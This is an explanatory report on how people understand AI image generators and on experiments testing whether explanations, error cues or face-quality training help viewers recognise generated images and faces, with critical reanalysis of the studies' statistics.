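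The belief also affects what people think about copying. Several of the Finnish participants worried about artists' work ending up in training data without permission, and "thief" was one of the common metaphors in the American study. Someone can object to training on pictures without permission and not believe that every output contains pieces of them. Confusing the two objections makes each easier to dismiss, since showing that a particular image copies nothing doesn't answer the complaint about permission.

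The idea that the software mixes existing pictures is closer to the truth than the idea that it retrieves them in one respect, because a typical output does depend on a great many pictures. But the software computes new pixels instead of pasting pieces of those pictures together. The theory about the cat and the vase is wrong for an image made from a prompt alone but nearly right for an edited photograph, where the table may still come from the camera. Even then, the cat would usually be new pixels rather than a photograph of a real cat.

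### If it understands the scene

A viewer who thinks the generator understands what it draws will look for reasons behind the details. They might take an extra finger for a stylistic choice, or assume that a tram nobody asked for means something.

In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), people explored images that AI had generated from their own data. One participant said she had realised that "the AI was using colors to represent my emotions", and she extracted colours from the images to find out how. She may have been right about a connection, since a model can learn from captions that people associate certain colours with certain moods. But different starting noise might have produced other colours from the same data, and she would have interpreted those instead.

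It is hard to tell how many people hold this belief about image generators. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 US adults, in which 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions and 47% said it doesn't, with a margin of error of almost 7 points. Cheng and colleagues found that people's metaphors for AI became 34% more human-like over time. They measured this by having a language model estimate how much more likely "he" or "she" would be than "it" in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher". This method picks up changes in wording that people may not notice, but it can't separate a belief from a figure of speech.

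Children also infer what goes on inside a system from what it produces. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes three views among the children it studied: that AI reasons inductively, that it reasons deductively, or that reasoning is simply something it does. In the last group, some children inferred that AI must reason because it is fast, and some associated its ability to generate things with an ability to reason. A child who makes that second association may take a more convincing picture as evidence of a cleverer system, and could easily come to trust what the picture shows.

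The belief that image models understand what they depict is also partly right. In training, a model learns regularities in how scenes fit together, and in some products a language model processes the meaning of the prompt before the image is generated. Whether this counts as understanding is debatable, but viewers don't need to settle the question, because even a painter who understood streets perfectly couldn't know how one particular street looked on a wet morning without seeing it.

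Some details in generated pictures are deliberate, but only in the sense that a person intended them. For example, whoever altered the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest presumably wanted her to look as if she were crying.

### When a rough idea is good enough

This doesn't mean that everyone needs to learn about noise and guidance. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that a mental model should help people predict what a system does and needn't describe the machinery. They give the example of a refrigerator, which people can use well without knowing any thermodynamics.

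They tested this on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts in the order that one algorithm had given them, with no explanation, and then guessed which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

- Availability: people readily recognise the concept behind the ranking.
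- Compactness: it forms a single idea rather than a combination of several.
- Alignment: people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

A complicated system can be easier to predict than a simple one. Participants predicted best when all three conditions held, even if the algorithm was a large language model. When one condition failed, they did little better than chance, even if the algorithm only counted words.

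How this applies to pictures depends on what the user wants to predict. The table shows what each belief would lead someone to expect, based on deduction rather than measurement.

| Question | It looks pictures up | It mixes pictures | It understands the scene | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What if I enter the same prompt twice? | The same picture | A similar mixture | A new version of the idea | A different picture |
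| Is there an original photograph of this scene? | Yes | No, but there is one of each part | No | No |
| What does AI show when it sharpens a blurred face? | The person's real face, from another photograph | Parts of other people's faces | The real face, worked out from the blur | A plausible face |

People who believe the software understands pictures would answer the first two questions well but get the third wrong, which could lead them to make a false accusation. Those who believe it mixes existing pictures would misunderstand sharpening but be rightly suspicious of the result. Telling users that the software makes up what the camera didn't record, guided by patterns from many other pictures, would help them more than any of the three beliefs. This explanation leaves out almost everything about diffusion, but it is enough to answer the question about the sharpened face correctly.

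People are unlikely to arrive at that sentence by practice alone. Popowski and colleagues' participants could see how the algorithm had ranked a whole feed before they made their predictions. People who use an image generator get similar feedback on their prompts, and soon learn that asking for rain produces wet pavements. But someone who uses AI to sharpen a photo of a shop sign won't find out whether the name it shows is the shop's real name unless they check. This could help explain why regular chatbot users knew no more than other people about where the answers come from.

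Most people had little practice generating images in 2025. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the share of people who generated images in a given week rose from 5% to 9% in a year. That share is probably higher now, but many people still only see images that others have generated, without the prompt or the other attempts.

### How confident people feel

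Surveys of confidence give very different results depending on the question. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how confident they were that they could tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report that 12% were extremely or very confident, 35% somewhat confident and 53% not too or not at all confident. 76% said being able to tell was extremely or very important.

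Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* found that 71% of US adults were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise such videos, while the comparable figure from Pew five months earlier was 47%. Americans probably didn't gain that much confidence in so short a time. Verasight asked only about video, and its scale had three levels that counted as confident, including "fairly". It also asked about recognising AI videos "when you see them", which covers missing an AI video but not mistaking a real one for AI, so a person who calls every video fake could honestly claim complete confidence.

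Neither survey tested whether people were right. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has compared confidence with performance, though not for AI images. In research published in April 2026, 89% of UK adults felt confident online and 72% felt confident judging whether information was accurate. When Ofcom showed social media users a fake profile, 88% of those aged 16 to 24 recognised it as fake. People aged 25 to 44 did worst, although they are highly active online.

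People who suspect an image is fake don't necessarily check it. For *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Keyrouz (2026) surveyed 36 Lebanese students and interviewed four. All 36 had seen something in the previous three months that they suspected was AI-generated, manipulated or false, but nobody established whether they were right. When they saw such content, 64% usually ignored it and 17% reported it. Keyrouz calls the survey exploratory and warns that it doesn't represent Lebanese students in general. Ignoring a suspicious picture does little harm unless the picture is real, in which case it hurts people like Saeed Ismail, whose fundraising strangers dismissed as AI.

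### Self-ratings and test scores

Many studies of AI literacy measure how competent people feel rather than how competent they are. According to Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review by Lintner found 16 AI literacy scales by mid-2024, of which 13 asked people to rate themselves and three tested them.

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating and a test. In the self-rating, they said how far they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". The test used multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one, they had to choose which of four classroom tasks about a video game called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied.

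The teachers' self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores. Correlations between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Correcting for the imprecision of both measures raises the highest correlation only to about 0.3. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, while another group of 59 rated themselves low and scored near the average.

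Zhang and colleagues analysed teachers with and without earlier AI literacy training separately, and found a group that overrated itself only among those with training. Training may raise confidence more than knowledge. But the teachers were not randomly assigned to it, so confident people may instead have been more likely to sign up.

Verí combined three other studies that compared self-ratings with test scores and found an average correlation of 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. If that average is right, self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and Verí found that the largest study reported inconsistent figures. The average could therefore change with better data, but it gives no reason to use self-ratings in place of a test.

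Among 514 German-speaking adults, scores on AICOS, the 51-question test from *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), correlated at only 0.04 with self-ratings. A bad test that produced random scores could explain this, but AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test, so they weren't random.

Self-described experts may not share the views of people who know a lot. In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), people who called themselves advanced or expert tended to have similar views on AI regulation to people with low knowledge scores. High scorers most favoured strict regulation, and the institute has a stake in that result because it campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

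Knowledge tests also have limits. Some questions in GLAT, a 20-question test of generative AI literacy, cover technical matters such as how a chatbot splits text into tokens. Zhang and colleagues object that teachers may get these wrong because they don't know the terms. Even so, GLAT scores predicted people's performance on tasks with generative AI better than self-ratings of ChatGPT skills did. Those tasks involved working with AI, which is a different skill from judging pictures.

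## Experiments that explain image generation to viewers

Few researchers have explained image generation to a randomly chosen group of people and compared their judgement with that of an untaught group. The results give little reason to think that a short explanation helps people recognise generated images. The experiments didn't test whether it helps people understand what a picture can show.

### Five short lessons and an untaught group

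Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 US adults online. They randomly assigned each person to a control group, which received no lesson, or to one of five short lessons:

- Written cues: five hints about common errors in generated images, such as merged fingers, skin that looks too perfect, objects that could not work, wrong shadows and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense.
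- Illustrated cues: the same hints, each with a generated picture that contains the error. In one, a man brushes his teeth at a mirror and his reflection holds the toothbrush in the wrong arm.
- A game: the same hints and pictures, with 30 seconds to click on each error and 10 points for finding it.
- Feedback: ten pictures to judge, half real and half generated. Participants learned at once whether each answer was right, but got no hints.
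- An explanation: one paragraph about how AI generates images, with no pictures and no hints.

The explanation of about 110 words told participants that AI looks at millions of example pictures, turns them into representations that only computers can understand, and learns patterns in how objects, people and places look. Once the AI is trained, people can ask it in writing for images, including scenes that nobody has ever seen and imitations of real people or places.

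Everyone then rated 15 pictures, ten generated and five real, on a four-point scale from "definitely fake" to "definitely real", and said whether they would share each one on social media. Two weeks later they judged a second set of 15. The researchers excluded people who failed attention or honesty checks, took an unusually short or long time, or gave the same answer to every picture. That left 1,112 participants, about 185 in each group, of whom 764 returned for the follow-up.

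| Group | Correct on generated images | Correct on real images | Average | Correct on generated images after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 61.3% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 63.5% |
| Explanation | 64.5% | 84.0% | 74.2% | 64.0% |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 72.1% | 63.6% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Written cues | 68.8% | 83.0% | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| Illustrated cues | 74.3% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 68.4% |

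The average matters here because the test contained 10 generated images and 5 real ones, so someone who called them all fake would get 67% right.

People who read the explanation recognised 3.2 percentage points more of the generated images than the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The written cues raised the score by 7.5 points and the illustrated cues by 13, and both gains were statistically significant. The gains were smaller when averaged across real and generated images. The illustrated cues added only 4.5 points, because that group did somewhat worse on real images, and the explanation added less than 2. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, also found that tips on spotting fakes improved detection.

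After two weeks, none of the lessons had a significant effect on how well participants recognized generated images. The illustrated group's lead over the control group had shrunk from 13 points to about 5.

### The second study

Geissler and colleagues had not preregistered this first study, meaning they had not published their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They therefore ran a preregistered study with the same lessons and pictures. They recruited 600 new participants and analysed data from 561 of them.

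| Group | Correct on generated images | Correct on real images | Average | Correct on generated images after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 68.5% | 83.3% | 75.9% | 68.9% |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 80.2% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Feedback | 69.2% | 85.0% | 77.1% | 74.9% |
| Game | 77.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 75.1% |
| Written cues | 79.8% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| Illustrated cues | 81.1% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 77.5% |

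Again, the explanation made no significant difference. The group that read it did 3.3 points better than the control group on generated images and 3.1 points worse on real ones, so the two groups' overall averages were almost identical.

The game raised the score on generated images by 9 points and lowered the score on real images by almost as much, so it seems mainly to have made people more suspicious. Only the illustrated cues had a significant effect after two weeks, so they have the best evidence of the five lessons.

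The second study shows that the results hold for other people, but it used the same 30 pictures as the first, so they may not hold for other pictures. All the generated images date from 2024 or earlier, and many came from DALL·E 3, Midjourney and DreamStudio. Half had gone viral, including fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of Paris covered in rubbish. In the first study, participants who had not been taught recognised the viral fakes about 13 points more often than the others. Some may have sensibly relied on knowing that Trump's arrest never looked like that, rather than on details in the picture. The researchers left out answers about pictures that participants said they had seen before, but people can remember a news story without remembering its picture.

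Current generators make fewer of the errors that the hints describe, so the hints might help less today. This matters less for the explanation, which did not mention errors.

### How large a benefit the studies could have missed

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the explanation had no effect. Individual scores on generated images varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.67 points among the 187 people in the control group and 21.92 among the 185 who read the explanation. The standard error of the difference between the groups is therefore

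√(23.67² / 187 + 21.92² / 185) ≈ 2.4 points

The 95% confidence interval for the observed difference runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.8. The first study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 7 points or more, and the second needed an even larger effect. Combining the two studies gives an estimated gain of roughly 3 points on generated images, with an interval from just below zero to about 7.

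So the explanation may have helped a little, but almost certainly less than the illustrated cues did. Even if a 3-point gain on generated images were real, it might come from viewers becoming more suspicious of images in general. In the second study, the loss on real images almost exactly cancelled the gain.

### Did the lessons make people distrust real photographs?

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons can improve detection without making people more sceptical of real images, but their evidence that scepticism does not increase is weak. They used an equivalence test, in which a lesson counts as harmless only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lies within a margin set beforehand, here 5 points either way. They report that every lesson in the first study was "undecided" on this test, meaning the results did not establish whether it was harmless, yet they treat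 their prediction of no added scepticism as supported.

For the illustrated cues, the interval on real images ran from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2. When the researchers included the answers they had excluded, which were about pictures that participants had seen before or that had not loaded properly, the illustrated group did significantly worse than the control group on real images. The second study is more encouraging because the two groups scored nearly the same on real images.

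In the first study, the explanation's interval on this test ran from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.7, which fits inside the margin. By Geissler and colleagues' own rule, that is evidence that the explanation did no meaningful harm, although they list the result as undecided. In the second, smaller study, the interval ran from a loss of 9.6 points to a gain of 3.4, so a moderate loss is still possible.

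Each person judged only five real images at a time, which is part of the problem. One mistake lowers a score by 20 points, so scores vary a lot and small changes are hard to detect. A test with more real photographs would better show whether a lesson makes people reject them.

### Confidence and sharing

An explanation could do harm by making people more confident without improving their judgement. Geissler and colleagues write that theirs increased confidence without improving accuracy on fakes, but their figures show no increase in confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read the explanation rated their confidence at 67.8 on average, against 68.0 in the control group. The description instead fits the feedback group, which was the most confident, at 74.2, and recognised the fewest generated images. None of these differences from the control group was significant.

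In the first study, the explanation did seem to make people more careful about sharing. Those who had read it were willing to share 8.8% of the generated images they recognised as fake, compared with 14.7% in the control group, a significant difference. The explanation had almost no effect on the sharing of fakes that people took for real, and both groups would have shared about a quarter of these.

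This comparison is less reliable than the others. It covers only the pictures that each person recognised, and a lesson can change which pictures those are, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. Willingness to share real photographs that people had recognised as real also fell, from 28.9% to 23.1%. That drop was not significant, but it suggests that the explanation group may have been less inclined to share pictures of any kind. And people may share a picture they know to be fake as a joke or a warning.

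The effect had disappeared two weeks later, and in the second study it was reversed. People who had read the explanation were willing to share 9.8% of the fakes they recognised, compared with 5.8% in the control group. After two weeks the figures were 11.7% and 2.7%, a significant difference.

Based on the sharing and recognition rates combined, the explanation group would have shared roughly 14 of every 100 generated images in both studies. The control group would have shared about 19 in the first and 9 in the second, so the conflicting results came from the difference in the control group. Geissler and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences between the samples. They are probably right, which means this explanation cannot be expected to reduce sharing.

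### What the explanation left out

The paragraph summarizes training reasonably well and distinguishes it from generation, a distinction only four people made in the 2022 Finnish survey. But it does not mention random noise or the removal of noise in steps. It also leaves out that a generated image need not match any real scene in its details, and that a generator can alter part of a photograph.

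Adding a sentence about noise might not have improved the scores. A picture can start as static and end up looking like a photograph, so knowing about the static doesn't tell a viewer what to look for. To help with detection, an explanation has to lead to something visible in the finished picture. One of the written hints did this by telling people that image generators lack a "structural understanding" of how objects work and interact, which can produce objects that could not function. The groups that received cues therefore also got a small piece of explanation. The experiment can't show how much that piece contributed, because it came with four other hints.

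Geissler and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the explanation or whether it changed their ideas about generators. Someone who thought AI searches a photo library could have skimmed the paragraph and still believed that afterward. The lack of improvement could mean that accurate knowledge doesn't help with detection, or that many readers never acquired it.

The test also contained no AI-edited photographs. Participants learned that "real" meant shot by a human and "fake" meant AI-generated, and had to choose one or the other. The results therefore can't show whether the explanation would help someone judge an AI-sharpened photo of a shop sign.

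To test whether explaining AI sharpening helps viewers judge its results, researchers could photograph many shop signs from far away and close up, then sharpen the distant photographs with AI. They would tell all participants that the photographs had been sharpened with AI, and a randomly chosen half would also read that the software makes up plausible detail. Everyone would then rate how likely each sharpened name was to be correct, and the researchers would check the names against the close-up photographs. A good explanation should lower people's confidence in the wrong names more than in the right ones. If it lowered confidence in both equally, it would only have made people more cautious.

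### A lesson with real faces and a synthetic one

Geissler and colleagues suggest that an explanation may work better when it shows people what the process produces. They cite *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) and say its participants watched real faces turn step by step into synthetic ones. The experiment's lesson was in fact much simpler, and it is doubtful whether it explained image generation at all.

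Chen and colleagues tested 237 people in the United States on faces made by two versions of StyleGAN. This is an older type of generator, trained by having one network make faces while a second tries to tell them from real photographs. Participants first judged 16 real and 16 synthetic faces without any lesson. They then had a lesson, judged another 32 faces, had a second lesson of the same kind and judged 32 more. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of lesson, and after exclusions the groups had these sizes:

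- 75 people learned about three kinds of error: odd glasses or earrings, blobs and strange skin texture, and faulty backgrounds.
- 72 people had the "generation" lesson.
- 90 people had both.

| Stage | Correct on synthetic faces | Correct on real faces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 52.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% |
| After the first lesson | 71.3% | 59.2% | 65.3% |
| After the second lesson | 70.0% | 56.8% | 63.4% |

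People became better at the task after the first lesson, but they also became more inclined to answer "synthetic". Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.41 to 0.80, and the criterion (c) moved from about 0.15 to −0.16, so people went from leaning towards "real" to leaning towards "synthetic". Average accuracy fell slightly after the second lesson.

Chen and colleagues had no untrained group, so they can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of practice. The control group in Geissler and colleagues' first study did not improve significantly between its two tests, which suggests that practice alone may not explain a gain of this size. But those participants judged different kinds of pictures, took the tests two weeks apart, and had no lesson telling them the exercise was about fakes.

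### How a lesson can raise scores and teach the wrong idea

In the generation lesson, participants pressed a button marked "Real Images" and saw three photographs of real people, then pressed a button marked "Deepfake" and saw one synthetic face. One of the three people matched the synthetic face in gender, one in race, and one in both. Participants did this eight times per lesson.

Chen and colleagues had generated the synthetic faces beforehand with a trained StyleGAN3 model, rather than making each one from those three photographs. The software assigned the real photographs at random within the categories of race and gender, and the lesson presented them as potential sources of the synthetic face. Someone who saw three faces followed by a fourth that shared features with them could easily conclude that AI blends a few people into a new one, which is a version of the common belief that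 generators mix existing pictures.

Chen and colleagues did not ask participants how they thought the faces had been made, so it isn't known how many drew this conclusion. One participant complained of having trouble "even after seeing the originals and the deepfakes", which suggests that this person thought the synthetic faces had been made from the real photographs.

The lesson seems to have worked anyway. Chen and colleagues found that all three kinds of training improved the detection of synthetic faces, with no significant difference between the groups on faces from StyleGAN3. When participants in the generation group wrote about the task afterwards, 39 of the 72 (54%) mentioned at least one of the errors that the other groups had been taught, although nobody had pointed these errors out to them. They apparently found the errors by comparing real faces with synthetic ones. So the examples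 were probably the useful part of the lesson, and the same pictures might have worked as well without an explanation of how AI made them.

Higher test scores therefore don't prove that a lesson has taught people how generators work. Someone who thinks AI blends three faces can still learn to notice a strange earring, but that false belief could lead them to search for the three "real" people behind a synthetic profile picture.

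Seeing real faces during the lesson may also have limited how suspicious people became of them. People who learned only about errors saw no real faces in their lessons, and their accuracy on real faces fell from 59.1% after the first lesson to 54% after the second, while accuracy in the other two groups hardly changed. The difference was larger among people who had scored above the median at the start. Over the whole experiment, their accuracy on real faces fell from 75.8% to 53.7% in the error group, but only from 77.7% to 71.9% in the generation group. Some decline is expected in people selected for a good first score, because part of that score was luck, but this should affect all the groups equally.

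What participants learned was of limited use on other faces. All the synthetic faces in the lessons came from StyleGAN3. Over the whole experiment, participants recognised 78.3% of the StyleGAN3 faces as synthetic, but only 50.5% of the StyleGAN2 faces, which had no obvious errors. Neither version works like the later diffusion models and token-based generators, so the results are a poor guide to how well people would detect a current model's output.

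### Telling people about the training data

An explanation can also describe a system's training data. Viewers who know that a generator's training pictures came mostly from one group of people might expect stereotypes in its output. The closest experiments concern classifiers, which sort existing pictures into categories instead of generating new ones.

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three experiments in which 769 people in total saw samples of the pictures used to train a prototype that recognised emotions from faces. In the first experiment, happy faces were mostly white and sad faces mostly Black, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. In the second, all the faces were white. The third, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, compared these sets with their opposites and with a set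 in which race and emotion were unrelated.

The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most people noticed no bias. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a problem, mainly when the unhappy faces were all Black. People relied more on the system's performance, and were more likely to call it biased when it misread the emotions of Black people and did well on white people.

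This leaves it unclear where people went wrong. Some may have failed to see the pattern in the pictures and would need someone to point it out. Others may have seen it without realising that a system trained on those pictures would make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Only these people would need an explanation of how training works.

People who judge a system by its results may find bias even harder to spot in an image generator than in a classifier, where a single mistake, such as labeling a smiling man "sad", can be obvious. A generated picture of a male judge is not obviously wrong, because many judges are men, so the imbalance shows only when someone counts a large number of pictures.

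A plain statement about the data can have more effect than sample pictures. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that cues about racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. This experiment did not involve an image generator either. If the result also holds for image generators, a developer could win trust by advertising diverse training data even if its product still made stereotyped pictures, which it could well do because guidance can exaggerate a small imbalance.

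Some research has examined explanations of image generators themselves, but it concerns moral judgement. A researcher who studies the psychology of art writes in Scientific American that the more people learn about the datasets, training and prompting behind AI art, the less morally comfortable they are with it. People seem to take in this information and change their minds because of it, but they can disapprove of how a picture was made and still be wrong about what it shows.

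## Experiments that teach viewers to spot generated images

In experiments by Geissler and colleagues, pictures of typical errors helped people recognise generated images more than an explanation of the technology did. Other researchers have given longer lessons about errors, and some have instead trained people to judge a face as a whole. Most of these lessons raised scores straight away. But the images came from generators that are now old, and few of the researchers checked whether the skill lasted.

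### How well people do without training

Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, asked 104 German-speaking adults to judge 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Half were photographs, and the other half were five pictures from each of five generators. Participants recognised 63.7% of the generated pictures overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, an early model from the developer of FLUX 3. These figures imply an average of about 72% for the other four generators.

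The 29% is based on only five pictures, which the researchers selected, so a different five might have given a very different result. The photographs came from free stock-photo websites, whose pictures tend to be polished. This may have made them harder to tell apart from the newer generators' pictures, which participants often described as "too perfect".

Older participants did worse. People who used AI tools, edited pictures or worked in the media did not do significantly better than others, and some of the more experienced participants seem to have been overconfident.

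Accuracy varies too much between studies for a single figure to describe how well people spot generated images. According to Högemann and colleagues, 50,444 people recognised 76% of generated pictures in a 2025 experiment by Kamali and others, while the 3,002 people tested by Frank and others in 2024 did slightly worse than chance on images. Cooke and others found that faces were harder to judge than landscapes, but Lu and others had found the opposite. Accuracy probably depends heavily on which pictures the researchers choose.

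Faces from StyleGAN, an older generator that many training experiments use, are especially convincing. In *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, super-recognisers (people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces) judged 57.3% of faces correctly, compared with 50.7% for a control group, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*.

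Some generated faces look more real to people than photographed faces do. In a University of Florida experiment, 126 people aged 18 to 89 rated 40 photographed and 40 generated faces. Younger and older participants both tended to rate the generated faces as more real, and 刘 (2026) reports in *AI生成的脸为何比真人更“顺眼”？* that the tendency was stronger among older people. Participants in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* told the two kinds apart better than chance, so not every set of faces has this effect.

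These figures probably overstate how well people can now spot generated scenes. Högemann and colleagues ran their survey in April 2025 and left out pictures containing text because their five models could not produce it well. The newest generators from OpenAI and Google can usually produce text well.

### Five families of error

The lesson that Kamali and colleagues gave to US intelligence analysts sorts the errors in generated images into five families. How generators work suggests a likely cause for each:

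- Anatomy: too many fingers, odd teeth or mismatched eyes. Training measures errors in predicted noise and never counts fingers, and an extra finger affects only a small part of the picture. Hands are also half hidden in many photographs, so even correct examples show different numbers of fingers. Kamali and colleagues include faces that drift towards a celebrity's, probably because famous faces occur so often in training data.
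- Style: waxy skin, cinematic lighting or too much fine detail. Strong guidance increases contrast, and tuning on human preferences rewards pictures that raters find attractive.
- Function: a bag strap attached to nothing, or a sign with garbled lettering. The model learns how objects look, and nothing in its training tests whether they would work. Small letters also suffer when the system compresses the picture.
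- Physics: shadows that point in different directions, or a mirror that reflects the wrong thing. Most generators compute pixels without first building a three-dimensional scene with lamps in it. A shadow and a street light can each look plausible where they are and still contradict each other.
- Culture: a scene that makes no historical or social sense. If most of the streets in the training data are modern, a prompt for a Victorian street may produce a modern parking sign.

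More training pictures, better captions and larger models can all reduce these errors, which is how hands and lettering improved.

### Half an hour with intelligence analysts

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues taught 32 analysts to spot generated images. An expert remotely presented 32 slides, with 50 generated images and 7 real ones, and asked the analysts to consider whether a picture showed any evidence of generative AI and whether it showed anything that generative AI tends to be unable to produce. The second question gives viewers a reason to accept a photograph as real, although the list of things AI can't produce keeps getting shorter.

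The researchers divided their test pictures into two sets, A and B, with similar mixes of portraits, full-body shots and groups. Some analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the others judged the sets in the opposite order. Each analyst saw 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 after it, which produced 2,544 usable judgements. The generated images came from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly.

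Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points). They attribute this mainly to real photographs, with a reported gain of 14.2 points, compared with 4 points on generated images. That would be unusual, because lessons about errors tend to make people better at catching fakes but worse at accepting real photographs as real.

However, these figures don't measure the effect of the lesson. Kamali and colleagues calculated how much each group improved and then subtracted one group's improvement from the other's. Let a and b be the accuracy of untrained viewers on sets A and B, and let T be the number of points that the lesson adds. The improvements are:

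- for the group that saw B first and A second, (a + T) − b;
- for the group that saw A first and B second, (b + T) − a.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2(a − b), so T cancels out. The result measures how much easier set A was than set B, and would be the same even if the lesson had taught the analysts nothing.

Finding the lesson's effect requires comparing trained and untrained viewers of the same pictures. Kamali and colleagues' regression results, which they round to the nearest point, allow this comparison.

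| Pictures | Correct without the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Set A, generated | 78% | 87% |
| Set A, real | 67% | 71% |
| Set B, generated | 77% | 84% |
| Set B, real | 61% | 63% |

The average gain is about 8 points on generated images (rough 95% interval 3 to 13), 3 on real ones (−4 to 10) and 5.5 overall (2 to 9). So the lesson helped, but less than Kamali and colleagues report, and the gain was clearest on generated images.

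Another of their analyses, which averages the two groups instead of subtracting one from the other, supports this reading. Sensitivity (d′) rose significantly, by 0.36. The analysts also leaned slightly more towards answering "generated", though that shift could be due to chance.

Some of the analysts' gain may come from practice, since there was no untaught group to compare them with. Five of the test pictures had also appeared in the lesson. Nobody tested the analysts again later.

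The analysts' comments suggest they learned to look for more kinds of error. Before the lesson, 58% of the comments mentioned anatomy, and some were as vague as "something looks off". Afterwards, 44% mentioned anatomy, and comments about objects that could not work became more common, such as "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Only 11 people commented both before and after the lesson, so these percentages partly compare different people.

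### Five minutes with faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tried a much shorter lesson, lasting about five minutes, in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Participants saw six StyleGAN3 faces with a note on what was wrong with each, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten practice faces, learned after each one whether they were right, and looked at the errors again.

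| Group | Fake faces recognised | Real faces called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 31% | about 46% |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 51% | 49% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | about 37% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 37% |

The trained groups' figures for real faces come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. The untrained groups' figures are estimates based on the average sensitivity and bias that Gray and colleagues report.

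Without training, ordinary viewers called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. Training corrected this, but they still did no better than chance, calling about half of each kind fake. Trained super-recognisers did clearly better than chance.

Gray and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which people saw a real face and a fake one side by side and chose the fake. Because each pair contained one fake, a general tendency to answer "fake" couldn't raise anyone's score. Ordinary viewers chose correctly 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, compared with 54% and 64% for super-recognisers.

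This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment because Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately. The trained groups also took longer over each face, with ordinary viewers averaging 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 without. Part of the benefit may therefore come from looking more carefully rather than from knowing which errors to look for.

The super-recognisers gained about as much from the lesson as other people. If they had already been relying on errors, a lesson about errors should have helped them less. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers notice something else about generated faces. Other researchers have tried to teach ordinary people to notice it too.

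### Learning from the whole face

This kind of training is based on the idea that generated faces are too typical. In *AI hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) argue that the algorithms favour the most common features in their training data. StyleGAN produces more near-average faces than people see in daily life. These faces seem familiar, so people take them for real.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) drew participants' attention to six qualities of a face: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They did not tell participants how to use these qualities to decide whether a face was real. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

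All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain. Dawel and colleagues also found that people's confidence matched their accuracy only after training.

BBC News Brasil's *Can you identify an AI-generated face?* (2026) puts the rise in scores at about 40% to 80%. This doubling is less dramatic than it sounds because people started below chance. Someone who scores 40% is reading the signs backwards, for example by taking symmetry as evidence of a real person. Reversing every answer would raise that person's score to 60%. About half of the gain could therefore come from learning what the signs indicate, and the rest from getting better at recognising them.

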